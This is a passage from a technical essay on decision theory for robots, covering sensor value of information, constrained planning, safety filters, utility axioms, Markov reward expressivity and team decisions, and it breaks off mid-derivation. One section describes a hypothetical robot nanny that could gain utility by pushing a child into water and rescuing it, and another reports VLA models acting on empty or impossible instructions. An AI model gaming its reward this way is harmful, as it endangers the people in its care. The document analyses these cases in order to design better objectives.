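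Some actions are useful mainly for what they reveal. Moore's example is testing a solution with litmus paper, whose colour depends on whether the solution is acid or alkaline. To learn from the test, an agent has to see the colour, know that the test has taken place, and know how colour depends on acidity. Poole treats looking as an ordinary action that changes the world, for instance by moving the robot to a spot where its sensor readings depend on the unknown fact. In both accounts, looking is one of the feasible actions, and the robot compares it with the others by expected utility.

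Suppose the delivery robot can take a second reading before it commits itself, and that the errors of the two readings are independent. After a first "open", going through is worth 0.913. The second reading will be "open" with probability 0.839, which raises the belief to 0.979, and the robot goes through. It will be "shut" with probability 0.161, which lowers the belief to 0.568, and the robot takes the detour. The expected utility with the second look is

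0.839 × 0.979 + 0.161 × 0.8 = 0.950

so the look is worth about 0.037. Of the 690 visits in 1,000 on which the first reading is "open", the second look turns the robot back on 111. On 48 of these the door is shut and the robot avoids a spill. On the other 63 it takes a detour it did not need.

After a first "shut" reading, a second look is worth nothing, because even an "open" reading would raise the belief only to 0.568, and the robot would still take the detour. If the time lost by looking is worth 0.02, the robot should look again only after "open". If it is worth 0.05, the robot should not look again after either reading.

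That calculation covers one extra look at a time. Two "open" readings after a "shut" would raise the belief to 0.855, enough to try the doorway. A robot that looks again after "shut", and once more if the result is "open", gains about 0.012 in expected utility before subtracting the utility lost by looking. The plan is worthwhile if each look loses less than about 0.009, though the first extra look would be worthless alone.

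The second reading must also be independent of the first. If glare on the glass fools the camera, another picture from the same spot will probably repeat the mistake, so the robot should move before it looks again. *Evidence-Gated Task and Motion Planning with Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds such movements into plans for longer tasks. The robot first acts to gather visual evidence, and the system then decides whether to go ahead, gather more, or halt. This allowed the robot to halt when an object it needed was missing.

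### Forbidding an action and penalising it

A designer who wants to prevent accidents can assign them a lower utility or restrict what the robot may do. Poole's robot gains 1,000 in utility for reaching a laboratory and loses 1,000 for crashing, which it may do on the stairs. From one room, the direct route to the laboratory door subtracts 50 and the safe route subtracts 70. A crash is 2,000 worse than success and the direct route saves 20, so the robot should risk the stairs whenever its chance of crashing is below roughly 1%. A larger penalty for crashing would lower that threshold, but not to zero.

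Boutilier and colleagues mention a different standard, in which a robot should reach its goal with sufficient probability while avoiding "disastrous" states with near certainty. The usual formal model for such requirements is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It keeps the reward r at each step and adds a separate cost c and a limit d. The robot looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E_π[Σ r_t] subject to E_π[Σ c_t] ≤ d

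where E_π is the average over courses of events under π. Because the cost is not part of the reward, no amount of fast delivery can make up for exceeding the limit.

Suppose the designer allows an average of 0.03 spills at the door per visit. Going through on every "open" reading causes an average of 0.06. With one reading per visit, the best permitted rule is to go through on a random half of the "open" readings, which gives an expected utility of 0.839. A penalty for spills does not reliably produce this rule. If each spill subtracts λ from the utility, going through after an "open" reading has an expected utility of 0.913 − 0.087λ. The robot goes through after every "open" reading if λ is below 1.3 and never if λ is above it. At exactly 1.3, going through and not going through have the same expected utility, so the penalty does not determine how often the robot should go through.

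A ban and a heavy penalty can produce the same behavior until circumstances change. With a penalty of 10 per spill, going through the doorway after one "open" reading is worth only 0.043, so the robot takes the detour, as it would if the designer had removed the doorway from its feasible set. If the detour is blocked and waiting in the corridor is worth 0, the robot with the penalty heads for the doorway, while the robot with the ban waits. The ban would keep it waiting even with an urgent delivery, so the designer has to foresee such cases.

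Banning an outcome is harder than banning an action. The door sensor sometimes reads "open" when the door is shut, so the only way a robot that relies on the sensor can guarantee that it never hits a shut door is to never try the doorway.

Designers can also put a *safety filter* between the planner and the motors. The planner proposes a command a, and the filter passes it on if the robot could still avoid harm afterwards. Otherwise the filter substitutes the nearest command that meets this test:

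a_safe = the a′ in A_safe(x) that minimises ‖a′ − a‖

Here x is the robot's estimated state and A_safe(x) is the set of commands that pass the test. A filter can use information that arrives late, such as a proximity reading taken half a metre from the door.

The planner should take the filter into account. Suppose the filter stops the robot in front of a shut door, and the robot then turns back and arrives very late, with utility 0.6 instead of 0. Trying the doorway is now better than the detour whenever the belief that the door is open is above 0.5. The prior is 0.7, so the robot should try the doorway even without a door sensor. A planner that ignores the filter would still choose the doorway only when the belief is above 0.8, and so would take needless detours.

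### How robots estimate what they can do

A language model asked how to deal with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help to a robot that doesn't have one. Ahn and colleagues' system, SayCan, dealt with this by giving every skill two scores. The language model estimated how likely the skill's name ℓ was to be the right next step for an instruction i. A *value function*, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from the current state s. The robot chose the skill with the highest product,

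p(success | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

and repeated the process until "done" won. In an empty space, every "pick up" skill scored low. Over 101 tasks in a real kitchen, adding the estimates of success nearly doubled performance.

The product can differ from the expected utility, because Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress and does no harm. Suppose going through the doorway has a usefulness score of 1 and a success chance of 0.913, while the detour has a score of 0.8 and a success chance of 1. The products are 0.913 and 0.8, the same as the expected utilities, because a spill has utility 0. If a spill had utility −2, the expected utility of going through the doorway would fall to 0.739, but the product would still be 0.913.

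SayCan also needed a fixed list of skills. Many newer robots instead use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that turns camera images and a free-form instruction directly into movements. Its set of skills is open-ended, and no one has a list of which instructions it can carry out.

The VLA does not reliably make that judgement itself. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, tested six trained models in a simulated kitchen. Given an empty instruction, all six started moving in every episode, and five of them completed some task in 30.5% to 94% of episodes. Two models also received instructions for impossible actions, and completed a task nobody had asked for in 61% to 73% of episodes. Jang and colleagues point to the training data, which pair every instruction with a demonstrated movement. The robot could physically hold still, but the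 data contained no examples of that as a response. An added instruction not to move without a task stopped none of the models. After further training on examples of holding still, the robot completed no tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless, but it still started moving when the instruction was impossible.

A separate component therefore has to judge feasibility, and no single method has replaced SayCan's value functions. *Dream What I Can* (2026) stays closest to SayCan's approach, combining a measure of whether the robot can reach a subgoal with a measure of how far the subgoal advances the task. In *DREAMSTEER* (2026), a learned model predicts the camera images that would follow each candidate sequence of actions, and a second model scores the progress shown in those images.

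Other methods rely on the robot's record of its own attempts. In *Learning Affordances at Inference-Time for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model planned instructions for a real robot arm, compared images from before and after each attempt, and recorded what had failed and why. The model read these notes before planning the next attempt. It prioritized instructions that had worked in similar conditions, then untried ones, then rewordings of failed ones. Success on multi-stage tasks rose over five attempts without further training.

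A VLA's internal features may contain an estimate of its chance of success that its outputs don't reveal. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict success from these features. Using it to choose among sampled actions raised the success rate at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3%, although not all other tasks improved.

Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026), in *iAm.md*, gave a programming agent a written description of a robot's body, sensors and software. With the description, the agent took 50 minutes to build a working program for a simulated robot to fetch a can. Without it, the agent had not achieved a successful grasp after 110 minutes. This was a single comparison. The format is also useful because it records what the robot cannot establish. For example, the gripper's controller can confirm that the fingers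 closed as commanded, but no sensor shows whether they are still holding anything, so the description lists that as unknown.

A robot that doubts its abilities also needs a way to respond. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a planning model that directs a separate VLA, and a benchmark that tests whether such a planner can predict if a task is possible, refuse unsafe commands and ask a person when it is uncertain. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the robot's response depends on the kind of doubt. If the instruction is unclear, the robot asks the user. If none of the actions its policy proposes would do the job, it asks for more training, which could add the missing action to its feasible set.

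## Utility: from a preference ordering to numbers

Once the designer has listed the feasible actions, the robot still needs a way to choose among them. The delivery robot's choice depends on the utilities of three outcomes, which are 1 for a prompt tray, 0.8 for a late tray and 0 for a spilled tray. Most people could easily rank these outcomes, but the 0.8 is much harder to explain. The order alone is not enough, though Hager and Durrant-Whyte's phrase "preference ordering" might suggest that it is.

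### One ranking, three ways to behave

Suppose the building's owner opens a shortcut, so that the detour adds only a few seconds and its utility rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The preference ordering is unchanged, with a prompt tray best, a late one next and a spill worst. Going through the doorway is still better than the detour when the door is open and worse when it is shut. But the robot should now try the doorway only if its belief that the door is open is above 0.95, and a reading of "open" raises that belief only to 0.913. The robot therefore takes the detour on every visit, whatever its sensor reads.

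A very long detour, with utility 0.2, also makes the sensor useless. The robot then tries the doorway on every visit, because even when the sensor reads "shut", the door is open with probability 0.226. The table gives the expected utility of three decision rules for each value of the detour.

| Decision rule | Detour worth 0.2 | Detour worth 0.8 | Detour worth 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always go through | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
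| Go through on "open", detour on "shut" | 0.692 | 0.878 | 0.925 |
| Always detour | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.950 |

The outcomes have the same order in every column, but each column has a different best rule. A designer who supplies only the order has therefore not determined what the robot should do, or even whether it needs a sensor. An order is enough if the robot knows the state, or if one action is best in every state. In other cases the robot has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss, so it needs to know how large each one is.

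### Preferences among gambles

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, that preferences can supply these sizes if they cover gambles as well as certain outcomes. Let A, B and C be gambles, counting a certain outcome as a gamble too. A ≽ B means that A is at least as good as B, and A ∼ B means that they are equally good. The gamble pA + (1 − p)C gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, state the four conditions in this form:

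| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Any two gambles are comparable |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | Preferences do not run in a circle |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for 0 < p < 1 | Mixing the same third gamble into both sides leaves the preference as it was |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, then pA + (1 − p)C ∼ B for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in between |

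Independence is the least obvious of the four, and Bowling and colleagues recall that it made people sceptical of the theory at first. Suppose a lift on the way to the door breaks down on one trip in ten, and the tray then stays in the kitchen whichever route the robot planned. Independence means that this risk does not affect whether the doorway is better than the detour, since it is the same for both.

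Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility u such that

A ≽ B exactly when u(A) ≥ u(B), and

u(pA + (1 − p)B) = p·u(A) + (1 − p)·u(B).

The second line is the rule for expected utility. It follows from the conditions on preferences, so we don't need a separate assumption that averaging is the right way to combine outcomes.

The proof constructs the numbers from gambles between the best outcome, a prompt tray, and the worst, a spill. Continuity implies that a late tray is exactly as good as some gamble between these two, and the late tray's utility is the chance of a prompt tray in that gamble. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a more complicated gamble with its equivalent makes the whole no better or worse. This leaves a single overall chance of a prompt tray, and a higher chance is better. For example,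 if a late tray has utility 0.8, equal chances of a prompt tray and a late one are as good as a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 chance of a prompt tray and a 0.1 chance of a spill.

The 0.8 therefore describes somebody's preferences, such as the building manager's. To find the number, one could offer the manager a choice between a late tray for certain and a gamble with a 0.5 chance of a prompt tray and otherwise a spill. One could then raise the chance to 0.9 and keep narrowing the interval until the manager prefers neither option. Bowling and colleagues use this kind of search in an algorithm that turns preferences into numbers. Trying the doorway is the same kind of gamble, so the robot should go through if it believes the chance of a prompt tray is above that same 0.8.

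### What the numbers mean

The utility is unique up to its scale and zero point. If u represents a set of preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function satisfies both lines of the theorem. The delivery robot would make the same choices if the utilities of a prompt tray, a late tray and a spill were 100, 80 and 0, or 3, 2.6 and 1. In the last version, the utility of a prompt tray is three times that of a spill, but this ratio is meaningless because a different zero point would change it. Ratios between gaps are meaningful because they are the same in every version. The gap between a late tray and a spill is always four times the gap between a prompt tray and a late one.

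Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, make a similar point about rewards, the numbers that many learning robots receive at each step. They argue that a reward of "7" has no meaning by itself. They compare rewards to the syntax of a language, meaning its words and the rules for combining them. The meaning of the rewards is the preference among ways of behaving that they express once the robot has added and averaged them. Two sets of rewards with different numbers can therefore mean the same thing, just as an active sentence and a passive one can describe the same event.

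### Outcomes that nobody can compare

Completeness rules out having no preference at all, which differs from being indifferent. Suppose the manager cannot choose between a robot that knocks and waits at each patient's door and one that enters at once and saves five minutes. An indifferent manager would choose the second robot if it saved six minutes instead. If the extra minute doesn't decide the choice, the manager has no preference between privacy and speed over that range. Bowling and colleagues cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962.

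Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, take their objection from biology. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and they argue that there is no fact about which is better. They conclude that no single number can represent the "goal" of a process that keeps producing such incomparable solutions. This argument is stronger for evolution than for a robot at a door, because grass and grasshoppers can both survive, while the robot has to take one route. But having to choose a route doesn't give the manager a preference, and a robot that chooses arbitrarily may well look more certain than the people it works for.

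An incomplete preference can be enough for some decisions. Suppose the manager will say only that the late tray's utility is between 0.7 and 0.95. After a "shut" reading, the detour is better for every value in that range. After an "open" reading, going through is better if the value is below 0.913 and worse if it is above, so the manager's preferences don't settle the choice. Narrowing the range to between 0.7 and 0.9 would settle both choices without fixing an exact number.

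### Harms that no gain can offset

Continuity implies that, however bad an outcome is, a small enough chance of it is acceptable for the sake of a better one. The robot would therefore accept some small risk of a spill to deliver a tray promptly. Many people would find this reasonable for spills but not for injuries to patients.

Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that preferences that meet the other three conditions but not continuity still have a utility, though it may be a list of numbers instead of a single one. The lists are compared *lexicographically*, like words in a dictionary, so later numbers matter only when all the earlier ones are tied. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple case in which two numbers are enough. It assumes one unsafe outcome, and any gamble with a chance of that outcome, however small, is worse than every gamble without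 it. The unsafe outcome then has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome has utility (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility.

Suppose a spill is the unsafe outcome. After an "open" reading, going through has an expected utility of (−0.087, 0.913), and the detour has (0, 0.8). The robot compares the first components, −0.087 and 0, and takes the detour. It would do the same with any imperfect sensor. If a spill instead had a single utility of −1,000, the robot would try the doorway once its belief that the doorway was open exceeded 0.9998.

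Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on discounting, a robot with lexicographic preferences always has a non-random policy that is best from every starting state. This is a practical advantage over the limits on average cost described earlier, because a robot with a limit on its average number of spills may have to choose at random.

The disadvantage is that the robot's ordinary utility would hardly ever affect what it did, because real risks are almost never exactly equal. If one route had two chances in a million of a spill and another had one, the robot would take the safer route even if it took an hour longer. If staying in the kitchen carried no risk, the robot would never set out. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic goals suit only objectives that cannot be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. They also mention an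 earlier algorithm that allows each objective some slack, so that less important objectives can still affect the choice.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that limits are normal for living things. An animal dies if its temperature or acidity gets too high or too low, so it has to keep both within bounds and gains little from pushing either further in one direction. They treat "gather food while keeping risk within a survival budget" as a limit on average risk, and use Bowling and colleagues' result that such goals can violate both independence and continuity.

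Independence fails for the delivery robot with an average limit of 0.03 spills per visit. Going through on every "open" reading causes 0.06 spills on average, so it breaks the limit and ranks below always taking the detour. Mixing each of these rules half and half with always taking the detour reverses the preference. The mixture that includes going through causes 0.03 spills on average, which is within the limit, and has an expected utility of 0.839, compared with 0.8 for the detour alone.

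Whether that counts against the preference or against independence depends on why there is a limit. If the manager dislikes each spill equally, a fixed penalty per spill would express this better than a limit on the average. But if an inspector closes the kitchen when the average rate exceeds 0.03, the average itself matters, and the reversal makes sense.

### What a designer can rank

The theorem doesn't determine what the gambles are about. A designer could rank states of the world, outcomes, actions in each state, whole histories or policies, and these rankings are not interchangeable.

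A ranking of outcomes helps the robot choose a route, because its choice affects which outcome occurs. A ranking of states doesn't help, because although an open door is better for the robot than a shut one, neither route opens the door. If we know which outcome each action leads to in each state, we can use the ranking of outcomes to derive the ranking of actions in each state that Hager and Durrant-Whyte mention.

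Assigning utility to single states can reward a robot for doing harm when it passes through several of them. Yun and colleagues imagine a robot nanny with a utility of 0.5 for the state in which it has rescued a child and −0.2 for the state in which the child is in the water. A robot that adds up these utilities gains 0.3 each time it pushes the child in and pulls it out again. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because one rescue and two rescues with a push in between both average 0.15. Yun and colleagues therefore propose two rules that score the whole sequence and take the robot's responsibility into account. A single rescue scores 0 under both rules, while the sequence with the push scores −0.1 under one and −0.05 under the other.

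Bowling and colleagues start from preferences among gambles over histories. This avoids the problem because a history includes how the child got into the water. A preference among policies then follows from the histories each policy tends to produce. Bowling and colleagues define goals without reference to any environment, so that the same goal can apply in different places.

A ranking of policies, in contrast, may hold in only one building. In the original building, where the door is open on 70% of visits, the best policy is to go through only after an "open" reading. In a building where the door is open on 98% of visits, the belief that it is open is still 0.860 after a "shut" reading, so the best policy is to go through every time. The manager's preferences among trays are the same in both buildings.

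### Goals as utilities with two values

Planning programs have usually used goals instead of utilities. A *goal* is a condition that an outcome either meets or doesn't, so one can treat it as a utility of 1 or 0. The expected utility of an action is then the probability that it achieves the goal.

No goal of this kind reproduces the delivery robot's behaviour. If the goal is to deliver the tray unspilled, the detour always succeeds, so the robot never tries the doorway. If the goal is to deliver the tray promptly, the detour always fails, so the robot tries the doorway even after a "shut" reading, because a 0.226 chance of success is better than none. The robot uses its sensor only if a late tray is worth less than a prompt one but more than a spilled one.

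Partial success at a goal also has utility 0. Suppose the robot has to deliver three trays and drops one. It can no longer achieve the goal, so every action it could now take has utility 0, and it has no reason to deliver the other two.

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, conclude that goals are not a sufficient basis for choosing actions. They consider utilities a better basis, but one that lacks many of the computational advantages of goals. They propose interpreting a goal as a preference for its condition to hold, other things being equal. Under this interpretation, "deliver promptly" means that a tray delivered promptly is better than an equally full tray delivered late. This can guide a planner in many cases, but it doesn't specify how much risk of a spill is justified for a prompt delivery.

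In 1998, Peter Haddawy and Steve Hanks combined goals with numerical utility in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*. They kept goals as the main structure but allowed for deadlines, partial satisfaction and resource use. Each of these additions gives outcomes values between 0 and 1.

### Deadlines and risk

A robot that is certain to reach its goal may still have several ways to do so. *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) compares the standards that planning programs use to choose among them. Some programs accept any plan that achieves the goal. Others minimise the average cost or, often in robotics, the worst possible cost. The most general standard Koenig considers is to maximise average utility, where utility falls as cost rises.

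Minimising average cost and maximising average utility lead to the same choice if nothing is uncertain or if utility falls linearly with cost. Otherwise they can differ. Suppose the east corridor always takes 5 minutes, while the west corridor takes 2 or 7 minutes with equal probability. The west corridor is faster on average, at 4.5 minutes. But if the tray is worthless after 6 minutes, the robot is always on time by the east corridor and late half the time by the west. If the tray is worthless after 4 minutes, the robot can be on time only by the west corridor.

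The same reasoning applies to attitudes to risk. Many people would prefer 4.5 million dollars for certain to an even chance of 10 million, although the gamble pays more on average. Koenig explains this with a utility of 0 for no money, 0.74 for 4.5 million and 0.95 for 10 million. The gamble then has an expected utility of about 0.48, compared with 0.74 for the certain payment.

A curved utility makes planning harder. Planners usually divide a long task into parts and solve each separately, but with a deadline, the best way to do one part depends on how long the others took. A robot with a 6-minute limit should take the east corridor if it starts at once, but the west corridor if it has already spent 2 minutes and has only 4 left.

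*Exponential* utilities avoid this difficulty. Let c be the total time in minutes and let the utility be −2ᶜ. The east corridor then has utility −32, and the west corridor has an expected utility of −(4 + 128)/2 = −66, so the robot goes east. If it has already spent 2 minutes, both utilities are four times as large, and it still goes east. Time already spent multiplies the expected utility of every option by the same factor, so the planner can ignore it.

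The base of the exponential sets the attitude to risk. With a base only slightly above 1, the robot minimises the average time and goes west, while a very large base makes it avoid the worst case and go east. For a soft deadline, where a tray loses a tenth of its remaining value every minute, the utility of a journey of c minutes is 0.9ᶜ. This equals the probability that the robot completes the journey if it has a 0.1 chance of breaking down for good in each minute. A planner that can only maximise the probability of success can therefore handle this utility too. Koenig uses such transformations to solve problems with exponential utilities by ordinary planning methods.

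### Rewards over time

A robot that works all day needs a utility for long histories. The usual method is to give it a reward r at each step and to add the rewards up, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. If the only reward is 1 on delivery, a delivery after c steps is worth γᶜ, which is the exponential utility for a soft deadline.

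The discount factor is therefore part of the robot's preferences, although it can look like a technical setting. If the detour adds 5 minutes, a discount factor of 0.956 per minute makes it worth 0.8. A factor of 0.99 makes it worth 0.95, and the robot stops using its sensor.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Many people who build learning robots take this *reward hypothesis* for granted. If the reward is not restricted further, the hypothesis follows from the four conditions. As Bowling and colleagues point out, one can define the reward for a step as the utility of the history up to and including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has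 happened so far, so calculating it may require a complete record.

Most robots instead use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current step. It is much easier to compute and plan with, but it can't express every goal.

### A task that no Markov reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some Markov reward makes exactly those policies best. Their main counterexample has two states with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states. No Markov reward makes exactly those two policies best.

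Suppose, for example, that the delivery robot shuttles between a north ward and a south ward, handing over a red or a blue tray at each. The staff want the two wards to get different colours, so "red north, blue south" and "blue north, red south" are equally acceptable, while "red in both" and "blue in both" are not acceptable.

A Markov reward can depend on the ward and on the colour of the tray handed over there. Let N(red) be the total discounted reward from always handing over red trays in the north, and define N(blue), S(red) and S(blue) in the same way. The two acceptable policies have values N(red) + S(blue) and N(blue) + S(red). The two unacceptable ones have values N(red) + S(red) and N(blue) + S(blue). Each pair adds up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both be better than both unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the unacceptable ones must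 be optimal too.

Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor, or how actions lead from one state to another, does not remove the problem. It also arises in natural tasks. For example, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the robot may pick any direction. In nearly all the settings they tried with small random environments, some tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became more varied.

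"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" also gives an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. The method compares each acceptable policy with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single action, and solves the resulting set of linear inequalities. However, the designer has to know the environment. In some cases a suitable reward exists for each of several environments, but no single reward works in all of them.

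### The fifth condition

Bowling and colleagues identify exactly what a Markov reward requires. Besides the four conditions on gambles, they need a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for step t followed by A. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) from 0 to 1 such that, for all gambles A and B over histories,

1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1 + γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) A.

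The condition is easier to understand in terms of utilities:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Putting the same step in front of two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, or leave it unchanged if the discount factor γ(t) is 1, but it can't reverse the difference. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when they can be represented by some Markov reward and a discount factor that may vary from step to step. They have checked the proof by computer.

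The staff's preferences about trays break the fifth condition. After a red tray in the north, the staff prefer a blue tray in the south to a red one, so by the formula u(blue) must be greater than u(red) for the south ward alone. After a blue tray in the north, they prefer a red tray in the south, so u(red) must be greater than u(blue), which contradicts the first inequality.

The theorem also limits how a designer may change the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is still harmless, but adding the same number to every reward can change the robot's choice. If the designer adds 0.1 to the reward for every minute of the journey, the detour's five extra minutes add about 0.46 after discounting. The detour is then worth 1.26, and the robot takes it even when it knows the door is open.

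A task that breaks the fifth condition may still have a reward if the designer changes what the reward can depend on. One option is to use *several rewards*. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that a set of Markov rewards can characterise any set of policies that don't involve randomness. For the wards, one reward could count red trays and another blue ones, with a minimum for each on every round. Combining several measures into one utility is a separate problem, and a weighted sum of these two counts would be a single Markov reward again.

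The other possibility is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the colour of the last tray, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the next tray has a different colour, which makes alternating best. One bit of memory is enough for the two wards. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives the smallest such memory for tasks of fixed length. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, every plan for the future is equally good after either of them, and this remains true after any further step. The test for the least a robot must remember in order to act is similar, but here the memory is used to evaluate what the robot does.

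## Several sensors or robots with one goal

Robots can have the same utility but different sensor readings. Suppose two delivery robots arrive at the door side by side, each with its own tray and its own sensor. The doorway is wide enough for only one. If both try to go through, they collide and spill both trays, whether the door is open or shut. Otherwise each tray has the same utility as before, and the hospital adds the two to get the shared utility.

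Marschak and Radner's theory of teams deals with problems of this kind. Each member i of a team receives its own observation zᵢ and acts on that alone, by a decision rule δᵢ. All members share one *team utility* L, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions. The problem is to choose all the rules together so as to maximise

E[L(θ, δ₁(z₁), …, δₙ(zₙ))]

where E is the average over the states and the observations.

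A robot on its own should go through on "open" and take the detour on "shut". Two robots that both follow this rule will usually collide when the door is open. If the two sensors' errors are independent, the expected team utilities are:

| Rules | Expected team utility |
|---|---|
| Both robots follow their sensors | 0.622 |
| Both always take the detour | 1.600 |
| One follows its sensor, the other always takes the detour | 1.678 |

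No other pair of rules does better than the pair in the last row, where one robot ignores its own sensor and takes the detour. Its reading can still help its partner. If it sends the reading, the partner can try the doorway only when both sensors read "open", which raises the belief that the door is open to 0.979. The expected team utility then rises to 1.704, a gain of about 0.026 per visit.

Messages take time, however, and readings lose value as they age. *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions* (Moeller and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares one fresh reading with an older but complete set. In its simplest example, two sensors measure independent signals with the same variance σ², such as the crowding in two corridors, and the task is to estimate their current average. One fresh reading leaves a mean squared error of σ²/4, because the other signal is unknown. Two readings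 that are both τ seconds old leave an error of (σ²/2)(1 − e^(−2τ/T)), where T measures how slowly the signals change. The single fresh reading is better once τ exceeds about 0.35T, which is about three and a half minutes if T is ten minutes.

A complete view is worth a longer delay when the members' actions affect one another. Moeller and Krishnamachari also consider agents that draw on a shared resource, where each is penalized for its own action and all are penalized for the total. For two agents, rules that use only each agent's own reading do better than the complete view once its delay exceeds 0.14T if the total has the same weight as each agent's own action, or 0.51T if it has four times that weight. Both results assume that an agent cannot combine its fresh reading with old ones from elsewhere.

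### Rules that no member can improve alone

In a *static* team, no member's action affects what another member observes, so each observation zᵢ = ηᵢ(θ) depends only on the state θ. The two robots at the door form a static team if they choose at the same moment. In a *dynamic* team, an observation may also depend on earlier actions. If one robot goes first and leaves the door open, the other's sensor reading depends on that action. Hager and Durrant-Whyte number the members in the order in which they act, so zᵢ depends only on θ and the earlier actions a₁ to aᵢ₋₁.

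One way to look for good rules is to improve one member's rule at a time while holding the others fixed. When no member can raise the expected team utility by changing its own rule alone, the rules are *person-by-person optimal*. The best team rules always have this property, but worse rules can have it too.

Suppose two robots are carrying a bed together, and each must choose corridor A or corridor B. The team scores 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. If both choose A, either robot would lower the score to 0 by switching alone, so this pair of choices is person-by-person optimal. Both choosing B would score twice as much, but the robots would have to switch together to improve their score.

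A robot should choose B if it estimates that the chance of its partner choosing B is above one third. If each robot independently chooses B with a chance of exactly one third, neither can gain by changing its own rule, but the expected score is 2/3, which is lower than under either settled agreement.

Radner proved in 1962 that if a static team's utility is smooth and concave in all the actions taken together, then, under some technical conditions, rules that no member can improve alone are the best for the team. This result doesn't apply to the bed carriers, because there is no intermediate action between taking corridor A and taking corridor B.

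### Sensors that may disagree

In Marschak and Radner's teams, members act only on the team utility. Hager and Durrant-Whyte call such a team *altruistic*. For their sensors they preferred an *antagonistic* team, in which each member also has its own utility and cooperates only if it gains by doing so. This is meant to let a sensor stay out of the joint estimate when it has made a mistake or is looking at a different object.

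They build the team utility from the members' utilities by a formula called an *opinion pool*. The pool has to rise when any member's utility rises, no single member may dictate it, and it must be indifferent between two rules if every member is. They give two examples, a weighted sum and a weighted product:

L = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ  or  L = c · u₁^α₁ · … · uₙ^αₙ

A sensor's utility for an estimate θ is taken to be the likelihood f(zᵢ | θ), the probability (or probability density) of the sensor's reading if θ were true. If all the exponents are 1, the product combines independent readings as Bayes' rule does.

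The two pools give different beliefs about the door when two sensors both read "open". The product gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for an open door and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for a shut one, so with the prior of 0.7, the belief that the door is open is 0.979. An equally weighted sum gives 0.9 and 0.2, the same as a single reading, so the belief stays at 0.913. Hager and Durrant-Whyte mention this lack of reinforcement as a criticism of the sum. The usual criticism of the product is that it assumes independent opinions. If the same glare makes both cameras misread the door, the second reading adds no information, but the product still counts it in full. Raising each reading's probabilities to the power of one half would bring the belief back to 0.913.

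### The test for consensus

To decide whether two sensors agree, Hager and Durrant-Whyte first translate their readings into a common description, such as the position of an edge in the room. If the errors follow bell curves with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, their test for a single quantity is

d² = (z₁ − z₂)² / (2(σ₁² + σ₂²)) ≤ 1.

Suppose two range sensors each have a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. If their readings are 3 centimetres apart, d² = 9/16 = 0.56, so the sensors agree and the joint estimate is the midpoint. At 6 centimetres apart, d² = 36/16 = 2.25, so they disagree. The limit for these sensors is 4 centimetres, where d² = 1.

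The derivation contains a sign error. The argument requires the utilities to be convex, meaning curved upwards, at the joint estimate. The paper gives the second derivative of the bell curve as a positive multiple of 1 − (θ − z)²/σ², which is positive near the peak. But a bell curve bends downwards near its peak. Its second derivative is

f″(θ) = ((θ − z)²/σ² − 1) · f(θ)/σ²

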